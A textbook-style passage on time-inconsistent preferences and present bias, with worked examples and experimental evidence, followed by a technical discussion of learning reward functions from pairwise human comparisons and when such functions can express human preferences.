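The argument assumes that weights depend only on delay, not on the calendar date. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, states this assumption explicitly by separating three properties. Stationarity means that adding the same delay to two payments doesn't change which one a person prefers today. Time invariance means that she gives the same answer to "now or in a week?" whenever someone asks. Dynamic consistency means, as before, that she later chooses what she planned. Any two of these imply the third. For example,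 if her plan for weeks 4 and 5 matches her answer about today and next week (stationarity), and her answer in week 4 also matches it (time invariance), then in week 4 she does what she planned (dynamic consistency).

Discount functions are linked to broken plans only if time invariance holds. A student whose rent is due in week 4 may discount at a constant rate today and still break a plan by taking the money in week 4. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz remarks that dynamic consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

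### A report to write on one of four Saturdays

The harm from present bias depends on whether the person anticipates it. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and then 13. The reward comes after the last Saturday and is the same whenever she writes the report, so it cancels out of every comparison. The only discounting is $\beta=\tfrac12$, which halves the weight of any loss that is not immediate.

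A person without present bias compares 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday. For the naive and the sophisticated person, waiting looks like this:

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, naive | Cost of waiting, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The naive person believes that from next week on she will behave as if she had no present bias. On the first Saturday she puts off the report because she expects to write it on the second, at a cost of 5 that now feels like 2.5. On the second Saturday she puts it off again, because the third Saturday's cost of 8 feels like 4, which is less than the 5 she would bear now. On the third, the next week's cost of 13 feels like 6.5, which is less than 8, so she delays once more and misses the best film.

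The sophisticated person works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting on the second Saturday therefore means writing the report on the fourth, which feels like 6.5, so she would write it on the second, which feels like 5. She knows this on the first Saturday, so she sees the mediocre film and writes the report a week later.

Foresight helps here, but it hurts when the reward is immediate. Suppose she has a coupon for one of the four films, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order. Without present bias, she waits for the 13. If she is naive, she waits until the third Saturday and then takes the 8, because half of 13 is only 6.5. If she is sophisticated, she knows in advance that she would take the 8 on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore be worth only 4 to her, so she would take the 5. That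 makes waiting on the first Saturday worth only 2.5, so she takes the 3.

Most people presumably fall somewhere between sophisticated and naive. Modellers describe them with another parameter, $\hat\beta$, the present bias a person expects to have later, which equals $\beta$ for a sophisticated person and 1 for a naive one. Partial awareness may not help at all. If the report writer's $\hat\beta$ is 0.65, she recognises 70 percent of her bias, but she still expects to write the report on the third Saturday, because 8 is less than 0.65 × 13. She therefore waits on the second Saturday and ends up writing it on the fourth.

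### Experiments that observe both the plan and the later choice

In many experiments, people choose on a single day between money now and more money later, and then between payments on two later dates. A shift towards patience in the second choice violates stationarity, but it doesn't show that anyone breaks a plan. In Halevy's experiment, people also chose again later. First-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 now and an amount between $99 and $110 a week later. On the same day they made the same choice for payments in weeks 4 and 5. They repeated that choice in week 4, when the $100 was immediate. Most were paid from parallel questions about $10, and a few in each class were paid from the $100 questions. In a second experiment, with a five-week gap, students did not know in advance that they would choose again, and only the later choice counted.

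A student's answers are the amounts at which she switches to the later payment. Comparing them shows which of the three properties she satisfies:

| Pattern in the $100 questions | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three answers equal | 41 | 22 |
| Not stationary, but keeps her plan | 15 | 3 |
| Not stationary, time invariant, changes her plan | 12 | 6 |
| Stationary, but changes her plan | 25 | 12 |
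| All three answers differ | 24 | 16 |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

Only the third row fits Strotz's explanation of a changed plan, and it includes people who become more patient. Only 3 students in the first experiment and 5 in the second show the exact pattern that present bias predicts. Ignoring differences of a dollar leaves these numbers unchanged, so they are not merely a result of requiring identical answers. Among the 61 students in the first experiment who changed their plans, 37 moved towards the immediate payment and 24 away from it, a split that chance could produce. Lack of cash seems to explain part of the impatience. Of 25 students who took every immediate payment in one of the $100 lists, only 4 answered "now or in a week?" the same way both times.

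Money is a poor test of discounting, however, because people can borrow, save and spend it at other times. A choice between dated payments may depend more on someone's bank balance than on how she discounts what she experiences. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger therefore compared money with unpleasant work in *Working over Time* (2015). Participants divided tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. The researchers found very little inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about effort. People with a stronger present bias for effort were also more likely to want a binding commitment, which is consistent with some of them foreseeing their own inconsistency. By Strack and Taubinsky's rough figures, people plan to do half the work on the earlier date but allocate 45 percent to it once it comes.

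Halevy questions whether effort itself makes the difference. Participants made their plans in a laboratory but revised them online, and the early and late decisions had different chances of being carried out. In a replication with equal chances, the shift was significant only when postponing work meant doing many extra tasks.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, also measured what people expect of themselves. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, immediately and on later dates, and predicted some of their own future choices. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which gives an estimated $\beta$ of 0.83. According to the summary on Rabin's website, participants understood only 9 to 18 percent of this bias, so on average someone with a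 $\beta$ of 0.83 would expect their own $\beta$ to be about 0.97 or 0.98. On this evidence, people are much closer to naive about their bias than to fully aware of it.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies. The estimated $\beta$ for money is 0.938 after correcting for selective reporting (95 percent interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias for effort lies between that for money and that for direct consumption. It therefore looks wrong to assign a person a single $\beta$ for all kinds of choices.

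The report writer postpones on the first Saturday only if $\beta$ is below 0.6, and none of these averages is that low. But a modest bias can do harm when costs rise slowly. A naive person with a $\beta$ of 0.83 postpones whenever tomorrow's cost is less than about 1.2 times today's. If the cost rises by 15 percent each time, she postpones every time, and after ten postponements the cost has quadrupled. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that even an arbitrarily small present bias can cause severe losses in this way.

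### What a date of completion reveals

Plans are expensive to collect, while records of when people file taxes or finish their work are plentiful. A discount function can only sometimes be inferred from these dates, even in the four-Saturday example, where every cost is known. An exponential discounter with $\delta=\tfrac12$ also writes the report on the last Saturday, but she planned to from the beginning. The sophisticated person's choice of the second Saturday is more informative because no exponential discounter would make it. She would need a $\delta$ below 0.6 to postpone from the first Saturday and above 0.625 not to prefer the third.

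Researchers usually don't know the costs either. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person who draws a new cost or benefit each day from an unchanging distribution and can act now or wait. Waiting may be sensible, since tomorrow's draw could be better. Suppose the task is compulsory, there are two days, and a quarter of people do it on the first. They could have a $\beta$ of one half and costs spread evenly between 0 and 20. The average cost is 10, which feels like 5 from a day away, so they act on the first day only if the cost is below 5. They could also have no present bias and a cost of 4 a quarter of the time and 12 otherwise. The average cost is still 10, so they act on the first day only if they draw the 4.

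Heidhues and Strack prove that this holds beyond small examples. They assume that the observer knows the exact probability of acting on each day and that the person is either sophisticated or fully naive. For any $\beta$ and $\delta$, and any pattern in which the probability of acting never falls as the deadline approaches, some distribution of costs and benefits produces that pattern. A falling probability would refute the whole model, but the timing cannot narrow down $\beta$. A rush before the deadline is therefore no evidence of procrastination, although researchers have used it to classify people choosing health plans.

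Assuming a shape for the cost distribution yields an estimate of $\beta$, but the estimate may reflect the assumption rather than the person's present bias. In one simulation, the person has no present bias ($\beta = 1$) and costs are uniformly distributed. An analyst who knows the mean and variance but assumes a normal, log-normal, logistic or extreme-value distribution estimates a $\beta$ between 0.561 and 0.819. The fit is so close that she would hardly notice the mistake.

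The same difficulty affects Markov decision processes with free reward functions. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing by the model's rule afterwards. Under the logit rule, choice probabilities reveal only differences in $Q$ between actions. One can pick any $Q$ with those differences, compute the state values $V$ that it implies, and set

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\delta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

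This works for every $\delta$ below 1, because the reward function can be adjusted to fit whatever the discounting doesn't explain. To separate discounting from reward, an analyst needs something that changes a person's future without changing today's reward. If two people miss equally good films today but face different films next month, any difference in what they do today must come from how they weigh the future.

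For the task with unknown costs, Heidhues and Strack suggest asking people each day what they would pay to be rid of it. The value of waiting for a better draw shrinks quickly as the draws run out, while a taste for postponing shrinks more slowly, so the amounts people state can distinguish the two. In their example, five days of such data do not usefully narrow the possible values of $\beta$, but twenty days narrow them to a small range if the observer already knows that $\delta$ is 1.

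### What a changed plan reveals

Strack and Taubinsky show that even when researchers observe both the plan and the choice, people who learn something in between can look present-biased when they are not. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only a fifth did when the snack arrived. Suppose that on four days out of five a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and on the fifth she has overeaten and prefers the healthy one by 5. A week ahead, not knowing which kind of day it will be, she does best to order the healthy snack (0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1). On the day, she switches 80 percent of the time because she now knows which snack she prefers, not because she is present-biased or has made a mistake.

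Strack and Taubinsky's general result covers options along a single scale, such as hours of work, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If the observer knows her full ranking in advance, her choices refute consistency only if she prefers one option to another when planning and then always prefers the other when choosing. This pattern almost never appears in real data. For the shift from 50 to 45 percent of the work, Strack and Taubinsky tried seven assumptions about what people learn and when, and two about how steeply the disutility of effort rises. All fit the same data exactly, with values of $\beta$ from 0.15 to 8.17. Some of these assumptions are surely less natural than others, but the data cannot show which are right. Knowing whether people also buy commitments does not settle the matter either.

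*Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) reports that such models are similarly hard to test on the choices consumers end up making, unless the observer sees several of those choices and assumes little about the form of the preferences.

This problem can be avoided when people can express the trade-off in something whose value to them stays the same in the meantime. Strack and Taubinsky, in the 2026 published version of their paper, say that such preferences can be "priced out". If a participant states how much work she would do for each wage, and the wage is paid far in the future, news about this week changes how burdensome she finds the work but not how much she values the money. They consider this plausible for Augenblick and Rabin's experiment. The estimate of 0.83 is therefore more trustworthy than one based only on how people divide tasks between two dates.

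Another source of error is the difficulty of calculating the effects of delay. Enke, Graeber and Oprea find that hyperbolic answers are associated with inconsistent choices and with people's uncertainty about their own answers, and are more common when the problem is more complex. Almost the same pattern appears in similar calculations that involve no delay. Some of the curvature in estimated discount functions therefore probably reflects a failure to compute compound discounting rather than a special preference for the present.

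### Uncertainty about the future and apparent impatience

An immediate payment is also certain, while a promised one may never arrive, or the person may not be there to collect it. Thomas Epper and Helga Fehr-Duda argue that this uncertainty makes people who weight probabilities as described in the previous section look present-biased, even if they discount time itself at a constant rate.

Suppose someone doesn't discount time but expects a 10 percent chance, in each period, that a promised payment will fall through. Under expected utility, the payment loses 10 percent of its value with each period of delay, which is exponential discounting. Under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve, the probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 have weights of 1, 0.712, 0.616 and 0.553. The first period of delay therefore lowers the payment's value by 29 percent, the second by 13 percent and the third by 10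 percent. A researcher who ignored the risk would estimate a $\beta$ of about 0.8.

Whether this person changes her plans depends on how she treats the risk she has already survived. If she waits and the payment is still on offer, it is certain again. If she then judges the remaining choice afresh, the 29 percent penalty returns and she takes the money, like the player who reaches the second stage of the gamble and takes the 3,000. If she still counts the earlier risk, she keeps to her plan. A gradual gain in trust has a similar effect. Halevy suggests that some students doubted at first that the experimenter would pay, but were willing to wait another week if the money was still there in week 4. This could explain part of the group who violated stationarity and kept their plans, although about half of that group became less patient about later dates, not more.

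Unlike a plain discount function, the weighting account predicts that present bias should fade when the immediate outcome is itself unlikely, because delay then removes no certainty. If every payment in the example is a tenth as likely as before, each period of delay, including the first, reduces a payment's value by about 5 percent. Reddinger (2025) tested the effect of certainty with workers who divided about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing first two days ahead and then again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain.

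The direction of the result fits the weighting account. If the result holds up, the common practice of paying for one randomly drawn decision has led experiments to understate present bias, because it makes each choice less than certain to count.

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger drew a more radical conclusion in 2012: that risk preferences are not time preferences. They asked people to divide money between an earlier and a later payment and varied the chance that each would arrive. If people maximise discounted expected utility, halving both chances should change nothing, because the common factor drops out:

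$$\tfrac12\,u(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^t u(y)=\tfrac12\big[u(x)+\delta^t u(y)\big]$$

Yet people divided the money differently. Hedging may be one reason. Separate draws decided the two payments, so splitting the money raised the chance of getting something from one half to three quarters, and someone who hates leaving with nothing would split more for that reason alone. To test this, Stephen Cheung repeated the experiment with positively correlated risks, as did Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong. Halevy reports that the differences remained significant, so hedging is not the whole explanation. Probability weighting is another possible reason. In the example above, halving both chances raises the relative weight of a payment one period away from 0.71 to 0.94, so the division should change even though the person has only one utility curve.

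A modeller may still want separate functions for risk and time, because in discounted expected utility the curvature of $u$ governs both how much a person dislikes risk and how much she dislikes having plenty in one year and little in the next. Someone may well mind one and not the other. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) states in general form that standard dynamic models cannot combine separate attitudes to risk and time with both dynamic consistency and indifference to when a risk resolves. A modeller who wants separate attitudes in people who keep their plans therefore generally has to accept that they also care whether they learn the result of a gamble today or next year, even if they can do nothing with the news.

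## Reward functions learned from pairwise comparisons

Utility curves and discount functions need measured inputs, such as an amount of money, a date or a number of hours. Much of what people care about in sequential decisions has no such measure. A driver may accept a scraped bumper to avoid a crash, but a researcher who wants to predict her driving has no scale for weighing scrapes against near misses. AI researchers ran into this problem when trying to build machines that act the way people want. They solved it by showing people examples of behaviour, asking which they prefer, and computing a reward function that accounts for the answers.

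### From answers to a reward function

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. The researcher starts with a Markov decision process that has no reward function and cuts records of behaviour into segments, each a short run of states and actions, such as three moves of a car on a map. A person sees two segments of equal length, with no rewards attached, and says which one she prefers. The researcher records the answer as two numbers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which are 1 and 0 if the person prefers segment $\sigma_1$, 0 and 1 if she prefers $\sigma_2$, and one half each if she has no preference.

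The researcher then assumes a preference model, a formula that gives the probability of each answer under any candidate reward function. The usual choice is the logit rule, applied to a score for each segment instead of the value of each option. It gives $P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2\mid\hat r)$, the probability that the person prefers $\sigma_1$ if her reward function is $\hat r$.

Finally, she searches for the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded answers most likely, which means minimising

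$$L(\hat r)=-\sum\big[\mu_1\ln P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2\mid\hat r)+\mu_2\ln P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1\mid\hat r)\big]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss again, but the researcher now adjusts the reward of every state and action instead of one or two parameters of a curve. The logit rule needs no $\lambda$ here, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. If 73 percent of answers favour $\sigma_1$, its score in the best fit is 1 higher than $\sigma_2$'s, and if 88 percent do, it is 2 higher.

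Pairwise comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change the predicted answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that no single reward function fits best unless the researcher fixes the reward of one reference option. Fixing that reward is harmless in a one-step choice, but not always in a longer problem.

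### Four ways to score a segment

According to *SP3O* (2026), most work still scores a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Three other scores also use the value of the situations the person passes through:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{partial return:}\quad & \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\\
\text{regret, with a minus sign:}\quad & -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]\\
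\text{change in expected return:}\quad & \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_T)-V^*(s_0)\\
\text{bootstrapped return:}\quad & \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)
\end{aligned}$$

The segment has $T$ steps and ends in state $s_T$. $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Regret here means the expected return that the segment's actions give up, not the emotion. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes the bootstrapped return, in which $V$ has no star because it is the person's own estimate of future return, which may be wrong.

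The two-stage gamble shows how the scores differ. Take a judge whose utility is proportional to money, in thousands, and who knows the odds. The start is worth 0.8 to her and the choice point 3.2. She looks at segments of one step:

| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives the first stage | 0 | 0 | +2.4 | 3.2 |
| Takes the lottery, wins 4,000 | 4 | 0 | +0.8 | 4 |
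| Takes the 3,000 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 3 |
| Takes the lottery, wins nothing | 0 | 0 | −3.2 | 0 |

Regret measures the quality of decisions and excludes luck, so winning and losing the lottery score the same, and only taking the 3,000 counts as a mistake. The other scores all rank the 3,000 above a losing lottery ticket. Partial return excludes the value of the position where a segment ends, so surviving the first stage scores zero and ranks below the 3,000. Bootstrapped return includes that value and ranks surviving above the 3,000. The change in expected return also subtracts the value of the player's starting position. Surviving then ranks above even a winning lottery ticket, because the player with the ticket was already in a good position.

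The scores often agree, so some experiments can't tell them apart. If two segments start in the same state, the starting value cancels, and the change in expected return predicts the same preferences as a bootstrapped return with correct values. In a deterministic environment, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is just $r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$. All the intermediate values then cancel, and the change in expected return equals negative regret, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. An experiment in such an environment therefore can't show whether people judge decisions or results.

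Knox and colleagues compare two driving segments to show why partial return seems wrong. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Partial return favours the first segment because that car has lost nothing so far. They suspect that most readers will prefer the second, though only experiments can show what people attend to.

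### Judges with mistaken beliefs

The regret model assumes that the person knows which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy object that people may be wrong about what follows from an action. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. In segment A it moves one step to the left edge, and in segment B it moves two steps in another direction. Segment A has the higher partial return (−1 against −2), whatever the person believes. But someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end may well choose B, and someone who thinks the robot will leave on the left and reappear on the right will choose A.

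Suppose the grid does not wrap around, but the person believes it does and chooses A. An analyst who fits the regret model and assumes she knows the map can explain her choice only with a large reward at the left edge. With bootstrapped return, $V$ reflects her mistaken belief, and the estimate of $r$ can still be right. Marklund and Van Roy check this with two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom wrongly believes the robot can pass through walls. Their choices differ, but the method recovers the same reward function from both.

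The method needs about 15,000 comparisons to get within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Comparing segments that end in the same place speeds up the learning, because the two values of $V$ cancel. The simulated people answered exactly by the formula, so the exercise tests the mathematics but not whether real people follow the formula. The proof behind the method assumes that people expect no segment to permanently affect the future, which is hard to accept for a choice such as whether to study for a degree.

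Partial return is bootstrapped return with $V$ set to zero everywhere, so an analyst who assumes bootstrapped return also recovers the reward of people who ignore the future. But an analyst who assumes partial return can get the reward wrong when people consider the future. For example, a chess player who only wants to win will often prefer segments in which the opponent loses a queen, and the analyst will conclude that she values capturing queens for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies this confusion with the same choice model.

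### The case for learning the reward

A researcher using prospect theory assumes in advance that people care about gains and losses of money, then estimates the shape of a few curves. With a learned reward function, people's answers to the pairwise comparisons determine whether a scrape, a detour or a late arrival matters, and by how much. The researcher doesn't need money outcomes, a reference point or a formula for utility. She must describe the states in enough detail to include what people care about, but she doesn't need to know beforehand which details those are.

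A learned reward function is more useful than a list of answers because, with it, the Bellman equation gives the best policy for any new map or set of odds. A few thousand judgements about short segments therefore yield predictions about long courses of action that nobody has judged. People can also compare events that no experiment could put them through, such as car crashes. They can give many answers in one sitting, whereas each participant in the real-money gamble of Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer did only one paid task.

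Leaving the reward function unrestricted may also limit what can be inferred from the answers. A similar problem arose with unrestricted costs and benefits, which made almost any pattern of dates compatible with any degree of present bias.

### Win $r$ or lose 10

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single choice. The safe action gives 0. The risky action wins $r$ or loses 10, each with probability one half, and then the task ends. The risky action is better on average than the safe one if $r$ is 11, but worse if $r$ is 9.

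Suppose a person compares completed segments by partial return and never makes a mistake. She prefers a win to the safe 0 and the safe 0 to a loss, whether $r$ is 9 or 11. Her answers show how she ranks the outcomes but not how much their rewards differ, and risky choices depend on the size of those differences. An analyst with unlimited answers could therefore still recommend the wrong action.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers always lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. By this definition, regret is identifiable but error-free partial return is not. A person who judges by regret prefers the risky action when $r$ is 11, even if it lost, and the safe action when $r$ is 9, even if the risky one won. Her answers show which action is better, but only because she has already worked it out herself. They also don't distinguish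 an $r$ of 9 from an $r$ of 2, which matters if the odds change, because with a 60 percent chance of winning, the risky action is better at 9 but worse at 2.

An analyst can also learn the distances from people's errors. Suppose a person follows the logit rule with a $\lambda$ of 0.1. If $r$ is 9, she prefers a win to the safe 0 in 71.1 percent of comparisons and the safe 0 to a loss in 73.1 percent. If $r$ is 11, she prefers the win in 75.0 percent. The log odds are proportional to the distances, so the analyst can compute $r/10$ from their ratio without knowing $\lambda$. This takes a lot of data, since the gap between 71.1 and 73.1 percent reaches two standard errors only after about 4,000 answers to each question. It also requires people's mistakes to follow the logit rule exactly. At a $\lambda$ of 1, she would prefer the safe 0 to a win of 9 only about once in 8,000 comparisons, so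 even occasional accidental answers would badly distort the estimate.

If the gamble can repeat, even error-free comparisons are enough to show how the reward for a win, $r$, compares in size with the reward for a loss, $-10$. The analyst shows the person one segment with a win and a loss and another with two safe rounds. The rewards total $r-10$ and 0, so the person prefers the mixed segment if $r=11$ and the safe one if $r=9$. Marklund and Van Roy use this idea to argue that long segments can replace lotteries. However, it works only if the person values a segment by adding up the rewards from each round, which someone with curved utility over her total winnings does not do.

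The most direct solution is to ask her whether she prefers the gamble or the safe 0, which is the kind of lottery comparison that Kahneman and Tversky used.

Under the partial return model, comparisons can leave two more things undetermined, and errors in people's choices do not reveal either. The first is a constant added to every reward. Suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of -1. Adding 2 to every reward raises the total of every three-step segment by 6, so comparisons between these segments stay the same. But each step now has a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. The second is the discount factor, which comparisons of one-step segments carry no information about because no reward in them is delayed.

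### Which preferences a reward function can express

Some preferences can't be written as a reward function at all, however much data there is. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which can. They start from a person's preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their axioms are the classic conditions for expected utility:

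- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles, though she may be indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: the condition that many people violate in the two-stage gamble.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If she satisfies all four, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and she ranks gambles by its average. A reward function then always exists. The reward for a step $t$ that follows the history $h$ is the utility it adds:

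$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

The sum of these rewards is the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, and such a function would be hopeless to learn. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

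In words, putting the step $t$ in front of both A and B multiplies the difference in their value by $\gamma(t)$, a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1, someone with an even chance of a concert or a lecture does not care which of them a half-hour wait would precede. Bowling and colleagues prove that a person satisfies all five axioms if and only if her utility has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

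This is the discounted return from the benchmark, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step.

The fifth axiom implies that an earlier step never changes how a person ranks what follows. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. Her preferences violate the axiom unless the description of the state includes last night's dinner. Violations are therefore often a sign that the state leaves something out.

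Violations of the other axioms are more serious. Someone might want the highest average winnings that leave her with at most a 10 percent chance of nothing. She would take a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. But if a coin toss decides whether she gets her choice or a sure 3,000, choosing the lottery gives her only a 10 percent chance of nothing and average winnings of 3,100, so she now prefers it. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example in which a second reward must not be negative on average. A person who puts safety before any amount of money violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe such preferences with several rewards in a strict order of priority. In practice, a single reward with a huge penalty for injury would usually predict the same choices.

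*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) stresses that the theorem also needs a rule for turning preferences over histories into preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that a person prefers one policy to another if, for all histories beyond some length, she prefers those it produces. This assumption excludes anyone who cares what a policy would do in a situation that never arises.

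Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that real people violate these axioms, citing Kahneman and Tversky. They respond by distinguishing a person's goals from her behaviour in pursuing them. This distinction protects the theorem but makes it less useful for predicting choices. If people's goals satisfy the axioms but their choices don't, predicting those choices also requires a theory of their errors, and it is hard to tell goals from errors.

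### Curved utility and a clock

A reward function can express more of the earlier models than one might expect. Take someone with a curved utility function $u$ over her total winnings. An extra 300 is worth less to her if she has already won 100, so no fixed reward for winning 300 describes her. But if the state includes the running total $W$, the reward for winning $x$ can be

$$r=u(W+x)-u(W)$$

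With square-root utility, the first 100 gives a reward of 10. The next 300 also gives a reward of 10, because it raises her total to 400, whose square root is 20. The rewards add up to the utility of the final total. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses an equivalent construction by Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder, which gives the whole utility as a reward at the end. Besides the current state, a person needs to keep track of only the running total. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a policy based on these two can produce the same distribution of totals as any policy that uses the entire past.

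The construction also works for the value curve of prospect theory, including loss aversion, as long as the reference point stays fixed. A learned reward function and prospect theory therefore differ mainly in how they treat probability weights and moving reference points.

Discounting works the same way if the curve stays fixed at the starting date. The state then includes a clock, and the reward at time $t$ is $D(t)\,r(s,a)$ with no further discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy a benefit of +30. Her discount function is $D(t) = 1/(1+t)$. At the start, the three steps are worth −1, −8 and +10 to her, so she plans to take them all. After she buys the membership, the remaining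 steps are still worth −8 and +10 because the clock has run from the start, so she exercises.

Lattimore and Hutter prove the general result that a person's discounting can change with age without changing any of her plans, provided that at each age her weights on the remaining dates are proportional to her original weights on those dates. Hyperbolic discounting that restarts every day does not meet this condition.

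### Abandoned plans and weighted probabilities

If the discount curve does start afresh, the buyer arrives at the gym, compares a cost of 16 now with a later benefit of 30 discounted to 15, and goes home. No reward function can express both her plan and her behaviour. At the start she ranks "buy, exercise, enjoy" above "buy, go home". Both plans begin with the same purchase, so any reward function that ranks them this way also makes exercising the better choice once she has bought. Adding information to the state does not help, because the two plans share the same state, past and time when she chooses.

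A reward function can still fit the behaviour on its own. If buying a gym membership has a reward of 1, exercising −1 and everything else 0, the best policy is to buy the membership and go home. This fits perfectly, but the interpretation is absurd because it implies that she likes memberships for their own sake and would buy one for a gym that was about to close. In advance, she herself values buying and going home at −1.

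Lattimore and Hutter describe a more extreme case. Someone who looks only two steps ahead can collect a prize worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on. She always prefers to wait one more step, so she never collects it. An analyst who learned a reward function from her behaviour would conclude that she enjoys waiting.

The analyst could instead write the discount function into the model and learn only the reward. The analyst must then also specify whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute, because a sophisticated gym buyer goes straight home and a resolute one exercises. Skalse and Abate prove that even then, observed behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy for her.

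Probability weighting conflicts with reward functions for another reason. Whatever the state includes, a plan's value under a reward function is the average value of its possible histories, weighted by their stated probabilities. If a fair coin decides between two plans, the value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of the plans, so no reward function can rank the coin toss above both. But under cumulative prospect theory, a person can prefer the coin toss to either plan, as with the earlier bet on winning 110 or losing 10.

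Bowling and colleagues discuss a case in which enlarging the state seems to solve such a problem. A coin flip gives someone 0 or 1, and she then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. She ranks plans by their average total minus a penalty $c$ times the variance. If $c$ is above 2, her best plan is to add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that she always ends with 1. If the state includes the running total, a reward function can produce this plan, but it does not express her preferences. At the same values of $c$, she prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, which violates independence. She also may not keep to the plan, because once the coin has given her 1, no uncertainty remains, and if she reconsiders then, she adds another 1. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) treats such preferences as inconsistent over time because their value is not linear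 in the probabilities, which is also the reason it gives for cumulative prospect theory.

If a person applies decision weights one stage at a time, a learned reward function can reproduce her choices as long as the odds stay the same. With the 1992 weights, an 80 percent chance of a prize counts as 0.607, so the learned reward for the prize has to be 0.76 times its true value to her. A 5 percent chance counts as 0.132, so the learned reward has to be 2.6 times the true value. An analyst could treat a likely prize and an unlikely prize as different outcomes, but the learned rewards would not cover new odds. The analyst could instead build the weights into the preference model and learn the reward given those weights.

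### What a good fit in one problem is worth

Any policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that assigns 1 to each action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) uses a subtler version, in which an arbitrarily small bonus for following an already optimal policy makes it the only optimal one. So a researcher who finds a reward function that explains everything a person does in a single problem has learned very little, because such a function always exists.

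Pairwise comparisons are harder to fit because the same reward function must be summed over the steps of many different segments. But if each segment has only one step, an unconstrained reward function can reproduce any consistent ranking of the segments.

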